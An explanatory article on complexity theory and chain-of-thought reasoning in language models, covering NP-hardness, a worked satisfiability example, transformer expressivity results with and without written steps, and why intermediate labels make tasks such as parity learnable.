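# Chain-of-thought prompting and annotated reasoning traces for NP-hard problems

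## What are NP-hard problems, reasoning traces and answer-only training?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. A reasoning trace is a record of such steps that a person or program writes beforehand, as an example in a prompt or as training data. Answer-only training uses many problems, each paired with only its final answer.

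NP-hard problems are a demanding test for comparing training on reasoning traces with training on answers alone. They include deciding whether a logical formula can be true, filling in large Sudoku grids and finding the shortest route through many cities. No known method quickly solves every case of any of these problems. Theorists have proved that written steps can make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable, but their theorems concern problems that a computer can solve quickly. The evidence about learning NP-hard problems comes from experiments with limited sizes, typical cases or approximate solutions. Distinguishing what the theorems and experiments show requires some terms from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need.

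### Solving and checking

Suppose a teacher wants to split 40 students into compatible pairs. Fortnow (2009) points out in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* that there are more than 300 billion trillion possible pairings. In 1965, Jack Edmonds found an efficient algorithm that avoids going through them all. If the teacher wants compatible groups of three instead, nobody has found a comparable algorithm. So a problem's difficulty depends on whether some method can avoid trying every candidate, not just on how many there are.

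Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the instance. An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one class list or one formula. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that it takes at most about n^k steps on every input of length n. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the running time at length n as the maximum over all inputs of that length, so one slow input is enough to raise it. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Polynomial-time algorithms are not always practical. Cook gives the example of a program that needs n^100 steps, which could never finish in practice even at n = 10. In most real cases, though, the important difference is between polynomial and exponential growth. Going from 30 variables to 60 in a formula raises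 the number of possible true-or-false assignments from about a billion to about a billion billion.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" comes with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone check the answer quickly. In Cook's notation, a problem L belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checking relation R and a number k such that

w ∈ L if and only if there is some y with |y| ≤ |w|^k and R(w, y).

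Here w is the instance, y is the certificate, and the bars denote length. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself may ignore the certificate. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates. One example is deciding whether a formula is false under every assignment. A single assignment that makes the formula true proves the answer is "no", but nobody knows a kind of evidence for "yes" that is always short.

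An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a formula true, is NP-complete. Leonid Levin independently developed a similar notion, and Richard Karp added 20 more problems in 1972. The teacher's problem of forming groups of three is also NP-complete, as is Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size.

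The P versus NP problem is whether P and NP are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ. On 3 December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the problem as still open. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a simpler, algebraic variant, the "VP versus VNP" conjecture, which many experts had seen as a prerequisite.

### Deciding, finding and approximating

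A satisfiability problem can require either a yes-or-no answer or a satisfying assignment. In theory, finding an assignment is not much harder than deciding whether one exists. Cook describes how to use a decision method to find one. The procedure sets the first variable to true, checks whether the formula is still satisfiable, switches the variable to false if it isn't, and then moves on to the next variable. This takes about n checks for n variables. The difference in difficulty is much larger in experiments. On a test with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, a model that guesses at random gets half the yes-or-no answers right, but it will almost never guess a satisfying assignment for 50 variables unless the formula has a great many of them.

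The goal of an optimisation problem is to find the best solution, such as the shortest tour through a set of cities in the travelling salesperson problem. It is easy to measure a proposed tour, but nobody knows whether there is always a short proof that no shorter one exists. This version of the problem is NP-hard but not known to be in NP. The related yes-or-no question of whether there is a tour below a given length is NP-complete.

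A near-optimal solution is often good enough, but NP-hard problems differ in how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the optimum. Fortnow cites an efficient algorithm by Sanjeev Arora that gets very close to the shortest tour when distances are straight lines on a map. For MAX-CUT, which asks how to divide people into two groups so that as many incompatible pairs as possible are separated, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that guarantees about 0.878 of the optimum. For the largest clique, the biggest group in which everyone is compatible with everyone else, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. A report that a model comes "within a few per cent" of the optimum therefore means little unless the reader knows which problem it solved and how well simple algorithms do on that problem.

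### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst inputs as their size grows without limit, and has no bearing on any single size. Sudoku, for example, is NP-complete only in its general version, where grids can be any size. The standard 9×9 version has a finite number of possible grids, so in principle a computer could answer every one from a lookup table.

NP-hardness also does not rule out success on the instances people meet in practice. Fortnow reported in 2009 that programs could solve travelling salesperson problems with more than 10,000 cities, and that satisfiability solvers in competitions could often settle formulas with a million variables. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Hecher and Fichte (2023) date the breakthrough in practical solving to around the millennium and describe a stark contrast with the problem's theoretical hardness. Cook allows that even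 if P and NP differ, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow suggests that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about.

If a language model solves most 9-by-9 Sudokus, or most random formulas with 50 variables, that does not contradict this theory. The result is evidence about those instances, and further tests are needed to show whether it extends to larger or less typical ones.

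### One formula, four records

A small formula makes the different kinds of training data concrete. It has three variables, each true or false, and four clauses:

1. (not x1 or x2)
2. (not x1 or not x2 or x3)
3. (not x2 or not x3)
4. (x1 or x3)

The formula is true when every clause is true, and a clause is true when at least one of its parts is. One could test all eight possible assignments, but it takes less work to guess one value and see what follows.

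If x1 is true, "not x1" is false, so clause 1 requires x2 to be true. Clause 2 then requires x3 to be true, because "not x1" and "not x2" are both false. But clause 3 requires x2 or x3 to be false. This contradiction means going back and making x1 false. Clauses 1 and 2 now hold whatever the other variables are. Clause 4 forces x3 to be true, and clause 3 then forces x2 to be false. All four clauses hold, and this is the only solution because every step after the choice of x1 was forced.

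Guessing, following forced consequences and backtracking after a contradiction is in outline the DPLL procedure, an algorithm from the early 1960s that underlies many modern solvers. A designer of training data can turn the episode into at least four different records:

| Record | What the model sees after the formula |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Satisfiable. |
| Certificate | x1 false, x2 false, x3 true. |
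| Solution path | Set x1 false. Clause 4 forces x3 true. Clause 3 forces x2 false. All clauses hold. Satisfiable. |
| Search trace | Try x1 true. Clause 1 forces x2 true. Clause 2 forces x3 true. Clause 3 fails. Go back and set x1 false. Clause 4 forces x3 true. Clause 3 forces x2 false. All clauses hold. Satisfiable. |

The bare answer offers nothing to check. The certificate is easy to check but contains no reasons. In the solution path, a reader can see from clauses 4 and 3 why x3 and x2 take the values they do. But the first line doesn't explain why x1 should be false, because the reason is in the failed attempt, which the path leaves out, as human-written solutions usually do.

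Leaving out the failed branch is harmless with three variables, since a model could work out that branch internally or remember the pattern, but it is a serious omission for large formulas. A method that always chose the right value for the next variable, without trying the wrong one, would find a satisfying assignment in one pass. Cook's conversion does this with the help of a perfect decision method. A model that learns from solution paths has to predict the outcome of a search that the paths leave out.

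A search trace includes the failed branches that a solution path omits, so it can be much longer. A solution path needs at most one assignment per variable, but the number of failed branches can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The difference is clearer for unsatisfiable formulas. Adding a fifth clause, (x1 or not x3), makes the example formula unsatisfiable. The branch with x1 true fails at clause 3, as before. In the branch with x1 false, clause 4 forces x3 to be true and clause 5 forces it to be false, so this branch fails too. The formula now has no satisfying assignment to give as a certificate, and the search has no successful path to write down. The trace has to show that both branches fail, so deleting the failed attempts would leave only the word "unsatisfiable".

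A trace that closes every branch is a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and there is reason to expect that such proofs cannot always be short. Cook notes that NP ≠ coNP, which most theorists also believe, is equivalent to saying that no proof system has short proofs for all formulas that are true under every assignment. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is such a formula. This has already been proved for some proof systems. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution, the system to which traces like the one above correspond, has no short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. A solver of this kind will therefore produce a long complete trace on those formulas, however it orders its guesses.

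### How a model learns from a record

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and in use it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the tokens that really came next in the training text become more probable. For a problem x and a record made of the tokens y1, y2, …, yT, training raises the sum

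log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1).

This sum has one or a few terms for the bare answer and dozens for the search trace, where each term concerns a small step.

Each term takes the earlier tokens from the record itself, so the model learns to predict every step from correct earlier steps. This is known as teacher forcing. When the model learns the line "clause 2 forces x3 true", the text before it already contains x1 true and x2 true, even if the model would have written something else there. In use, the model has no record and works from the steps it has written itself. If it writes x2 false by mistake, it has to continue from a situation that its training data may never have contained.

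Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model already trained on a large body of general text, giving it example outputs to imitate. Any of the four records can serve as the example output, so a comparison between answer-only training and training on traces can use the same model and problems and change only the text after the formula.

Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new problem, and the model continues the pattern. A trace used this way can show the model a format or a method, but the model can use only abilities it gained in earlier training.

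### Where the idea came from

Neural-network research on mathematics used written steps well before today's chat models. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a worked solution, called a rationale, in ordinary language and formulas. Roughly a third of the problems came from sources such as practice questions for graduate admissions tests, and paid online workers wrote the rest by varying them. The model had to write the rationale before choosing an option. It answered 36.4% of the test questions correctly, while the baseline models scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options.

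That gap is weaker evidence for written steps than it looks, because the baselines also learned to generate rationales. Unlike them, the better model could carry out arithmetic operations while writing. The evidence for the rationales is that the proposed learner failed without them, because there were too many possible programs to search through. One of the printed rationales is a short search trace. The problem is to find which of several functions has a certain property, and the solution tries option A, which fails, and then option B, which works.

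Four years later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to write intermediate results in a marked section of text before the answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records the sum of the last digits, 6 with 1 to carry, and then the sum of the next digits and the carry, 8. Scratchpad and answer-only models were each trained on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. The scratchpad models learned the task above a certain model size, but the answer-only models did not learn it even at the largest size tested, one billion parameters (adjustable weights). On numbers with nine and ten digits, the answer-only models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved steadily as model size increased. Success on instances larger than those in training is called length generalization.

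The same contrast appeared when the models evaluated polynomials. Fine-tuning on direct answers gave 31.8% accuracy, and fine-tuning on scratchpads gave 50.7%. A much larger model, with four examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, scored 8.8% with direct answers and 20.1% with scratchpads. But scratchpads did worse than direct answers when Nye and colleagues trained models on only 374 programming tasks to predict the output of Python programs written by people. The model that traced each program line by line got 5% right, and the model that answered directly got 10%. Tracing improved considerably once they added programs the model had generated to the training data.

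Jason Wei and colleagues named chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, with the steps written in everyday language, and large models then produced similar steps for new arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. The method required no fine-tuning or special format for each algorithm, which contributed a lot to its popularity.

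Long addition, evaluating a polynomial and running a program line by line all have a fixed procedure in which each step follows from the one before, so a correct trace never contains a wrong guess. Solving a satisfiability problem can involve wrong guesses, even when the trace is correct. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, observes that neither scratchpads nor chains of thought maintain alternative candidate states. A search trace has to write out the alternatives one after another, as the record above does with x1 true and then x1 false.

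## How much computation does a chain of thought add?

Written steps can show a language model how to solve a problem during training, and can give it more computation to solve the problem when it is used. Theorists can study the extra computation without training a model. They ask what a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, could compute with ideal weights, and how that changes when it can write a given number of tokens before answering.

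### One pass has a fixed depth

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small calculation then combines what each position has collected. All positions do this at the same time. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes this computation wider but never deeper. A model with 40 layers processes information in about 40 rounds, whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

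Boolean circuits make this idea precise. A circuit is made of gates, each computing a simple function of its inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through between an input and the output. Checking a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem takes very little depth. For the four-clause formula in the previous section, NOT gates flip the negated variables, one OR gate per clause checks that clause, and an AND gate combines the results. A formula with a million clauses needs many more gates but no more depth.

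*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if they can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The proofs assume that the model's numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to count positions and average over the whole input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with a constant number of bits the limit drops to AC0, the same class without majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

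Some problems in P appear to lie outside TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a Horn formula is satisfiable. Each clause in a Horn formula has at most one variable without a "not", as in clauses 1 to 3 of the earlier example. A solver can decide such a formula by following forced consequences, without guessing, but each consequence may depend on a long series of others. A single pass therefore seems too shallow even for the deductions that a solver makes between two guesses. This conclusion assumes the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P, which nobody had proved as of August 2026.

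### Written tokens as memory

When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. The first layer of the next pass can then use a result that took every layer of the previous pass to compute. A chain of T tokens allows T passes in sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed how much computation a chain of thought adds by designing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine the new state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves.

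The transformer never writes out the whole tape. Each token records only what changed in one step: the new state, the symbol written and the move. To write the next token, the model has to know which symbol is now under the head, and it finds out in three operations:

1. It adds up all the recorded moves, which gives the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that position.
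3. It retrieves the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote B, so the symbol under the head is B. If the head has never visited a cell, the model uses the original input or a blank. The latest token contains the current state, so the model can apply the right rule. The model generates one token for each step of the machine.

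The hard part is finding the matching step. Attention computes averages, so at step i the model has the head position h only in the form h/i, and two visits to the same cell give different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a rescaling operation that transformers already contain. They define

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y),

which does not change when x and y shrink by the same factor. So φ(h/i, 1/i) equals φ(h, 1) at every step, and the inner product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the two positions are the same.

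The construction assumes logarithmic precision, attention that averages evenly over the highest-scoring positions, and small changes to the usual masking and normalisation. It is uniform, meaning one set of weights works for inputs of every length. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### What longer chains can solve

Let CoT(t(n)) be the class of problems that some transformer solves by writing on the order of t(n) tokens, and TIME(t(n)) the class that a Turing machine solves in on the order of t(n) steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Merrill and Sabharwal's result is

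TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The left side follows from the simulation. The right side holds because a Turing machine can also run the transformer, which makes n + t(n) passes and attends to at most n + t(n) tokens in each. If t(n) is a polynomial, both bounds are polynomial, so transformers with polynomially long chains solve exactly the problems in P.

| Chain length for an input of n tokens | What a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve |
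|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine does in linear time, and nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Li and colleagues explain that chains of log n tokens add little because a fixed vocabulary allows only polynomially many of them. A shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. Longer chains can add more. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that if r(n) is at least the input length, then for any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve some problems that chains of length r(n) cannot. So no single polynomial length is enough for all of P.

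Li and colleagues also showed that constant-precision transformers with a chain of thought can solve the problems in a larger class, P/poly. In their construction, each token gives the value of one gate in a circuit. The position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text, contain the wiring diagram, so a chain of T tokens can evaluate a circuit with T gates. But a circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so each input length needs its own transformer. In this non-uniform setting, a designer can build different information into the model for each length, which is why P/poly even contains some problems that no algorithm can solve. A real language model uses the same weights for every input length, so the uniform result is closer to practice.

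Experiments by Li and colleagues help separate the effect of extra computation from that of extra information in the training data. They trained some small transformers to write intermediate results and then use them, and others to predict the same results as extra outputs that were never fed back as input. One task was to compose a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects, which shallow circuits probably cannot do. Only the models that could reuse their intermediate results did this well, while accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. On addition modulo 7, which shallow circuits can do, the extra outputs alone were enough for inputs of moderate length.

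He and colleagues ran the opposite test, erasing the chains of models that had learned to write them. On a similar task with 60 possible answers, their small transformers answered correctly at every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements, but fell to chance without the chain. Reinforcement learning did not change this. Open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. Nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in a single pass, so the losses show only that these models relied on their chains.

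### The limit for NP-hard problems

Running a fixed transformer for a polynomial number of tokens is a polynomial-time algorithm, so if such a model solved every instance of an NP-hard problem, P would equal NP. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) state this consequence in *Reasoning About Reasoning*. The argument depends only on the model's weights being fixed, so it applies to models trained on answers, on solver traces or with rewards. Choosing tokens at random is unlikely to avoid this limit, since most theorists also doubt that efficient randomised algorithms for NP-hard problems exist. Extending the conclusion to a non-uniform family of models requires the stronger conjecture that NP is not contained in P/poly.

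This limit, like NP-hardness, does not rule out models that solve most instances, and it does not apply to exponentially long chains. A chain can go through all 2^n assignments of a formula, or search by backtracking, as in a transformer that Pan and colleagues designed for 3-SAT, which is satisfiability with three variables per clause. Writing one token per assignment at 100 tokens a second would take about four months for 30 variables and more than 300 million years for 60. Backtracking is usually much faster, but Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) note in *PENCIL* that satisfiability still requires exponentially long chains under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

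### How long a chain has to be

Proving that a particular problem needs a long chain is difficult. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a general method. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) time, and one pass of a transformer takes n² time, the chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. But almost no specific problem has a proven time bound large enough to make this method useful. Chains of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, so proving that satisfiability needs longer ones would be even harder, because it would also prove P ≠ NP.

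Researchers have instead proved bounds for much easier problems, using simplified transformers. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer that gather information from the text, reads from exactly one position. They prove that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input when such a transformer computes parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), a middle digit of a product or the median of a list, or decides whether a path connects two points in a graph.

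The proof of the parity bound shows that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, fixing only some of the input bits can fix the answer. Parity stays undetermined until the last bit is fixed, so its chain must grow at least as fast as the input. The bound doesn't follow just from every bit affecting the answer, because that is also true of checking whether all the bits are 1, which a single attention head can do by looking for a 0. Amiri and colleagues also show that, for parity, a chain of meaningless dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to replace the written steps. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers still succeeded when the chain kept only every second or third step, but not when it left out many more.

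Tomlinson and colleagues use a different simplification. They cut the input at an arbitrary point and let only a short summary and a few individual tokens cross the cut each time the model writes a token. This also gives minimum chain lengths proportional to the input length for graph connectivity, for whether most bits are 1, and for finding three numbers with a given sum. Parity, however, needs no chain in their model, because a one-bit summary is enough. The minimum length therefore depends on the assumed bottleneck. Both sets of bounds are for worst-case inputs.

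The predicted growth appears in practice. Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on instances of their three problems, with sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell towards chance as the instances grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect and the number of tokens rose roughly linearly with instance size. When the prompt limited the written reasoning to 50 or 100 words, accuracy dropped on the larger instances, although 200 words were enough for two of the three problems. A fixed token budget will fail on such problems once the instances are large enough, even though ordinary programs solve them almost instantly.

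### Searching in limited memory

A backtracking search can take exponential time but needs little memory. The solver has to store only its current partial assignment, with at most one value per variable, and the alternatives it has yet to try. When a branch fails, the solver can discard the details. An ordinary chain of thought keeps every token, so the text grows with the running time and eventually fills the context window, the maximum length of text that the model can process.

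PENCIL, the method of Yang and colleagues, removes finished work from the text. The model learns to write three special markers, which open a subtask, separate its working from its result, and close it. When the closing marker appears, a simple program deletes the working and the markers and leaves only the result. In the earlier example, the attempt with x1 true would shrink to a note that it failed, and the model would continue with x1 false. Subtasks can contain other subtasks, like function calls in a program.

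Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on traces of the DPLL procedure for random 3-SAT formulas. The formulas had about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which random 3-SAT is hardest. The ordinary chain of thought and PENCIL both had a window of 2,048 tokens and used the same markers, but only PENCIL deleted anything. Each test had 100 formulas, half of them satisfiable.

| Variables | Answer only | Ordinary chain | PENCIL |
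|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| 8 | 51% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary chain of thought failed when its traces were longer than the context window. With ten variables, the longest trace had 13,804 tokens, and deletion cut the longest text to 2,507. The reduction was larger for quantified Boolean formulas, which add "for all" and "there exists" to satisfiability. Their maximum fell from 151,661 tokens to 649, and PENCIL again answered every test question correctly. These problems are tiny, since ten variables have only 1,024 assignments. The experiment is good evidence that memory was the bottleneck, but it provides little evidence about formulas of practical size.

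Results were similar on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses written clues to work out who lives in which house and, in this version, who owns the fish. With three houses, both methods scored 99%. With five, PENCIL reached 97% with a 25-million-parameter model, while the ordinary chain scored 25%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Yang and colleagues also proved that if a Turing machine takes T steps and uses S cells of tape, a fixed transformer with PENCIL can reproduce its computation by generating on the order of T tokens while never holding more than on the order of S at once. A polynomially large context window is therefore enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains all of NP. The model keeps generating until its text is more than twice as long as the information it still needs, then replaces the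 text with a summary. Summarising after every step would also save memory, but would multiply the running time.

Deletion does not reduce the number of tokens the model must generate, so a search that takes exponentially many steps still takes exponentially long. By the end of the search, PENCIL has also deleted the failed branches that prove a formula unsatisfiable, so anyone who wants to check the verdict needs a separate copy of the deleted text.

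## Why can training on steps succeed where training on answers fails?

A transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem in P, given suitable weights. Whether training finds those weights depends on what the examples contain. Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to learn from inputs and answers alone, because the answers provide almost no information about how to improve the weights. Adding intermediate results to the examples can make these functions easy to learn. The clearest example is a small puzzle about odd and even numbers.

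### A parity with hidden positions

In the bit-subset parity problem, the input is a random string of d bits, and the answer depends on only half of them. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The positions of those bits are the same in every example but are not given to the learner.

Suppose d is 8 and the hidden positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6. In the string 10100100, the bits in those positions are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Three of them are 1, so the answer is 1. An answer-only example contains just the string and the answer.

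Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, add the parities of pairs of bits to the training text. The bits at positions 1 and 3 have parity 0, those at positions 4 and 6 have parity 1, and these two results together have parity 1, which is the answer. The text after the input is therefore 0, 1, 1. For longer strings, the results form new pairs until only one remains. A string of d bits is followed by d/2 − 1 tokens, counting the answer.

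Anyone who knows the positions can do this computation at once, but finding them is hard. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

### Why answers alone give so little signal

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the average error. This works well when a slightly better model makes slightly fewer mistakes, which is not the case for parity. Suppose a model has found three of the four correct positions, 1, 3 and 4, but uses position 5 instead of 6. Its prediction is right exactly when bits 5 and 6 are equal, which happens half the time, so it does no better than guessing.

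The mathematics shows how weak the signal is. Write each bit and each answer as +1 or −1, so that a parity becomes a product. If f is the model's output, y the correct answer and ∇f the effect on the output of a small change in each weight, then the gradient of the average squared error is

2 E[f ∇f] − 2 E[y ∇f],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden positions. It measures how strongly the answer correlates with each entry of ∇f.

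Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero, which makes them orthogonal. No single function can correlate strongly with many orthogonal functions, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of its square. With 600 million candidate parities, a typical correlation is at most about 1/24,500 of the function's size, and detecting it in random data takes on the order of 600 million examples. The gradient is therefore almost the same for every choice of hidden positions, and small numerical errors can mask the remaining difference.

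An intermediate result gives a much stronger signal than the final answer. The first result depends on two positions, and a 32-bit string has only 496 pairs of positions. Each later result also depends on two earlier tokens, both already in the training text.

### A theorem about small steps

The main theorem of Wies and colleagues concerns a family of yes-or-no problems with a size parameter d. It has two parts:

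- With intermediate labels, a simple sequence model can reach any error rate ε > 0, and the number of gradient updates it needs is polynomial in d and 1/ε.
- Without them, every polynomial-time learning algorithm has an error rate above 1/2 − ε, for any constant ε > 0. In other words, it does hardly better than guessing.

The second part depends on unproved assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. For parity, an exponential gap holds without such assumptions, but only for a narrower class of learning algorithms.

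The model in the proof is an Elman network, an older design that reads one token at a time and revises a list of numbers as it goes. Training changes only the weights that control these revisions. The number of gradient updates the proof requires grows polynomially with the length of the text, but exponentially with both the number of earlier tokens that any one step depends on and the degree of the polynomial that describes the step. A step that finds the parity of two bits needs only two tokens and a polynomial of degree two. If s is the number of ones in the pair, 2s² − 4s + 1 equals 1 when s is even and −1 when s is odd. Without intermediate labels, the answer depends on d/2 tokens at once, so the number of updates required for the guarantee grows exponentially with d.

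Small steps would be of little use if mistakes accumulated quickly. With teacher forcing, the model receives correct earlier steps during training, but in use it relies on its own. If it would predict every step for an input correctly given the correct earlier steps, it will also generate every step correctly by itself and reach the correct answer. The answer can therefore be wrong only on inputs where at least one teacher-forced prediction is wrong. By the union bound, the share of such inputs is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. A 256-bit string has 127 steps, so if each is wrong on at most one input in 10,000, the final answer is wrong on at most 1.27% of inputs.

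Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base (about 110 million parameters) on strings of 8 to 256 bits. They counted a task as learned when accuracy on new strings passed 60%, and accuracy usually rose above 95% soon afterwards. They trained most models for 100,000 steps, but without intermediate labels they extended this to 300,000 steps for 16 bits and 2 million for 18 bits. At 32 bits, the model learned nothing in more than 2 million steps without the labels, while the same architecture learned the task easily with them.

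In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity of this kind in a single gradient update. Training uses teacher forcing, and the error includes every intermediate result. The feedforward layer applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1, that turns the average of two bits (again written as +1 or −1) into their product. Training therefore only has to find the two positions that each step should attend to.

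Before training, attention spreads evenly over all earlier tokens. Near zero, φ behaves like a square plus a constant, and squaring a sum of bits produces the product of every pair. Only one of these products always equals the correct intermediate result, so the gradient favours the two positions in that pair. A large enough update then moves nearly all the attention to them. The theorem shows how much information about the hidden positions the gradient contains once the steps have labels, but it does not predict that an ordinary transformer will learn parity in one update, because this architecture suits the task so well. Kim and Suzuki also proved that the model can learn from chains it generates itself, without teacher forcing, in a logarithmic number of updates if it has additional data for checking its intermediate steps.

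### How far the separation extends

Parity is hard to learn from answers for some algorithms and easy for others. Each example gives a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination can find the hidden positions from about d examples in about d³ operations. The lower bound that Wies and colleagues use applies to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at each update, but not to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from specially designed starting weights. Kim and Suzuki add the correction that the lower bound holds when an adversary chooses the small errors in the gradient, but not for every kind of small error. Their own version, for finite sets of examples, also assumes an adversary. The failure of BERT-sized models at 32 bits suggests that ordinary training has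 the same difficulty in practice, but that experiment tested only one architecture.

By the general theorem, a model can efficiently learn any function in P if it is trained with enough intermediate labels. Every such function has a polynomial-size circuit for each input length. Wies and colleagues write the output of each gate as one token, after the outputs of the gates that feed into it. Each token then depends on only a constant number of earlier tokens, so the argument for parity still applies.

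Showing that training on answers can fail requires functions in P that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from answers. Pseudorandom functions, which come from cryptography, are candidates. They are easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key their outputs look random, however many one collects. An algorithm that could learn such a function from inputs and outputs would break it. A full record of the computation, however, would reveal the intermediate values that a cipher's user keeps secret.

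In all these results, the labels come from someone who already knows how to solve the problem. For example, writing the pair parities requires knowing the hidden positions. Wies and colleagues use a number of sub-tasks proportional to d in their parity result, and leave open whether a constant number could bring a similar advantage.

### Examples needed and time needed

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that training on steps can succeed even with a model far simpler than a neural network. A linear predictor multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It cannot compute the parity of two bits a and b in one step, but it can in two. It first writes c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and then answers 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1. A chain of linear predictors can carry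 out any efficient computation by repeating such steps, and each predictor is easy to learn when the training data contain the correct output of its step.

Malach proposes "length complexity", the number of intermediate tokens that a type of model needs for a task, as a third requirement of learning, besides examples and time. These requirements can trade off against each other, so a shorter trace, though quicker to write and read, can be much harder to learn from. If each step may combine up to k bits, a parity over n bits needs about n/k steps, but gradient-based methods need roughly (n/k)^k time to learn a step. For 100 bits, going from k = 2 to k = 10 shortens the chain from about 50 steps to 10 but raises (n/k)^k from 2,500 to ten billion.

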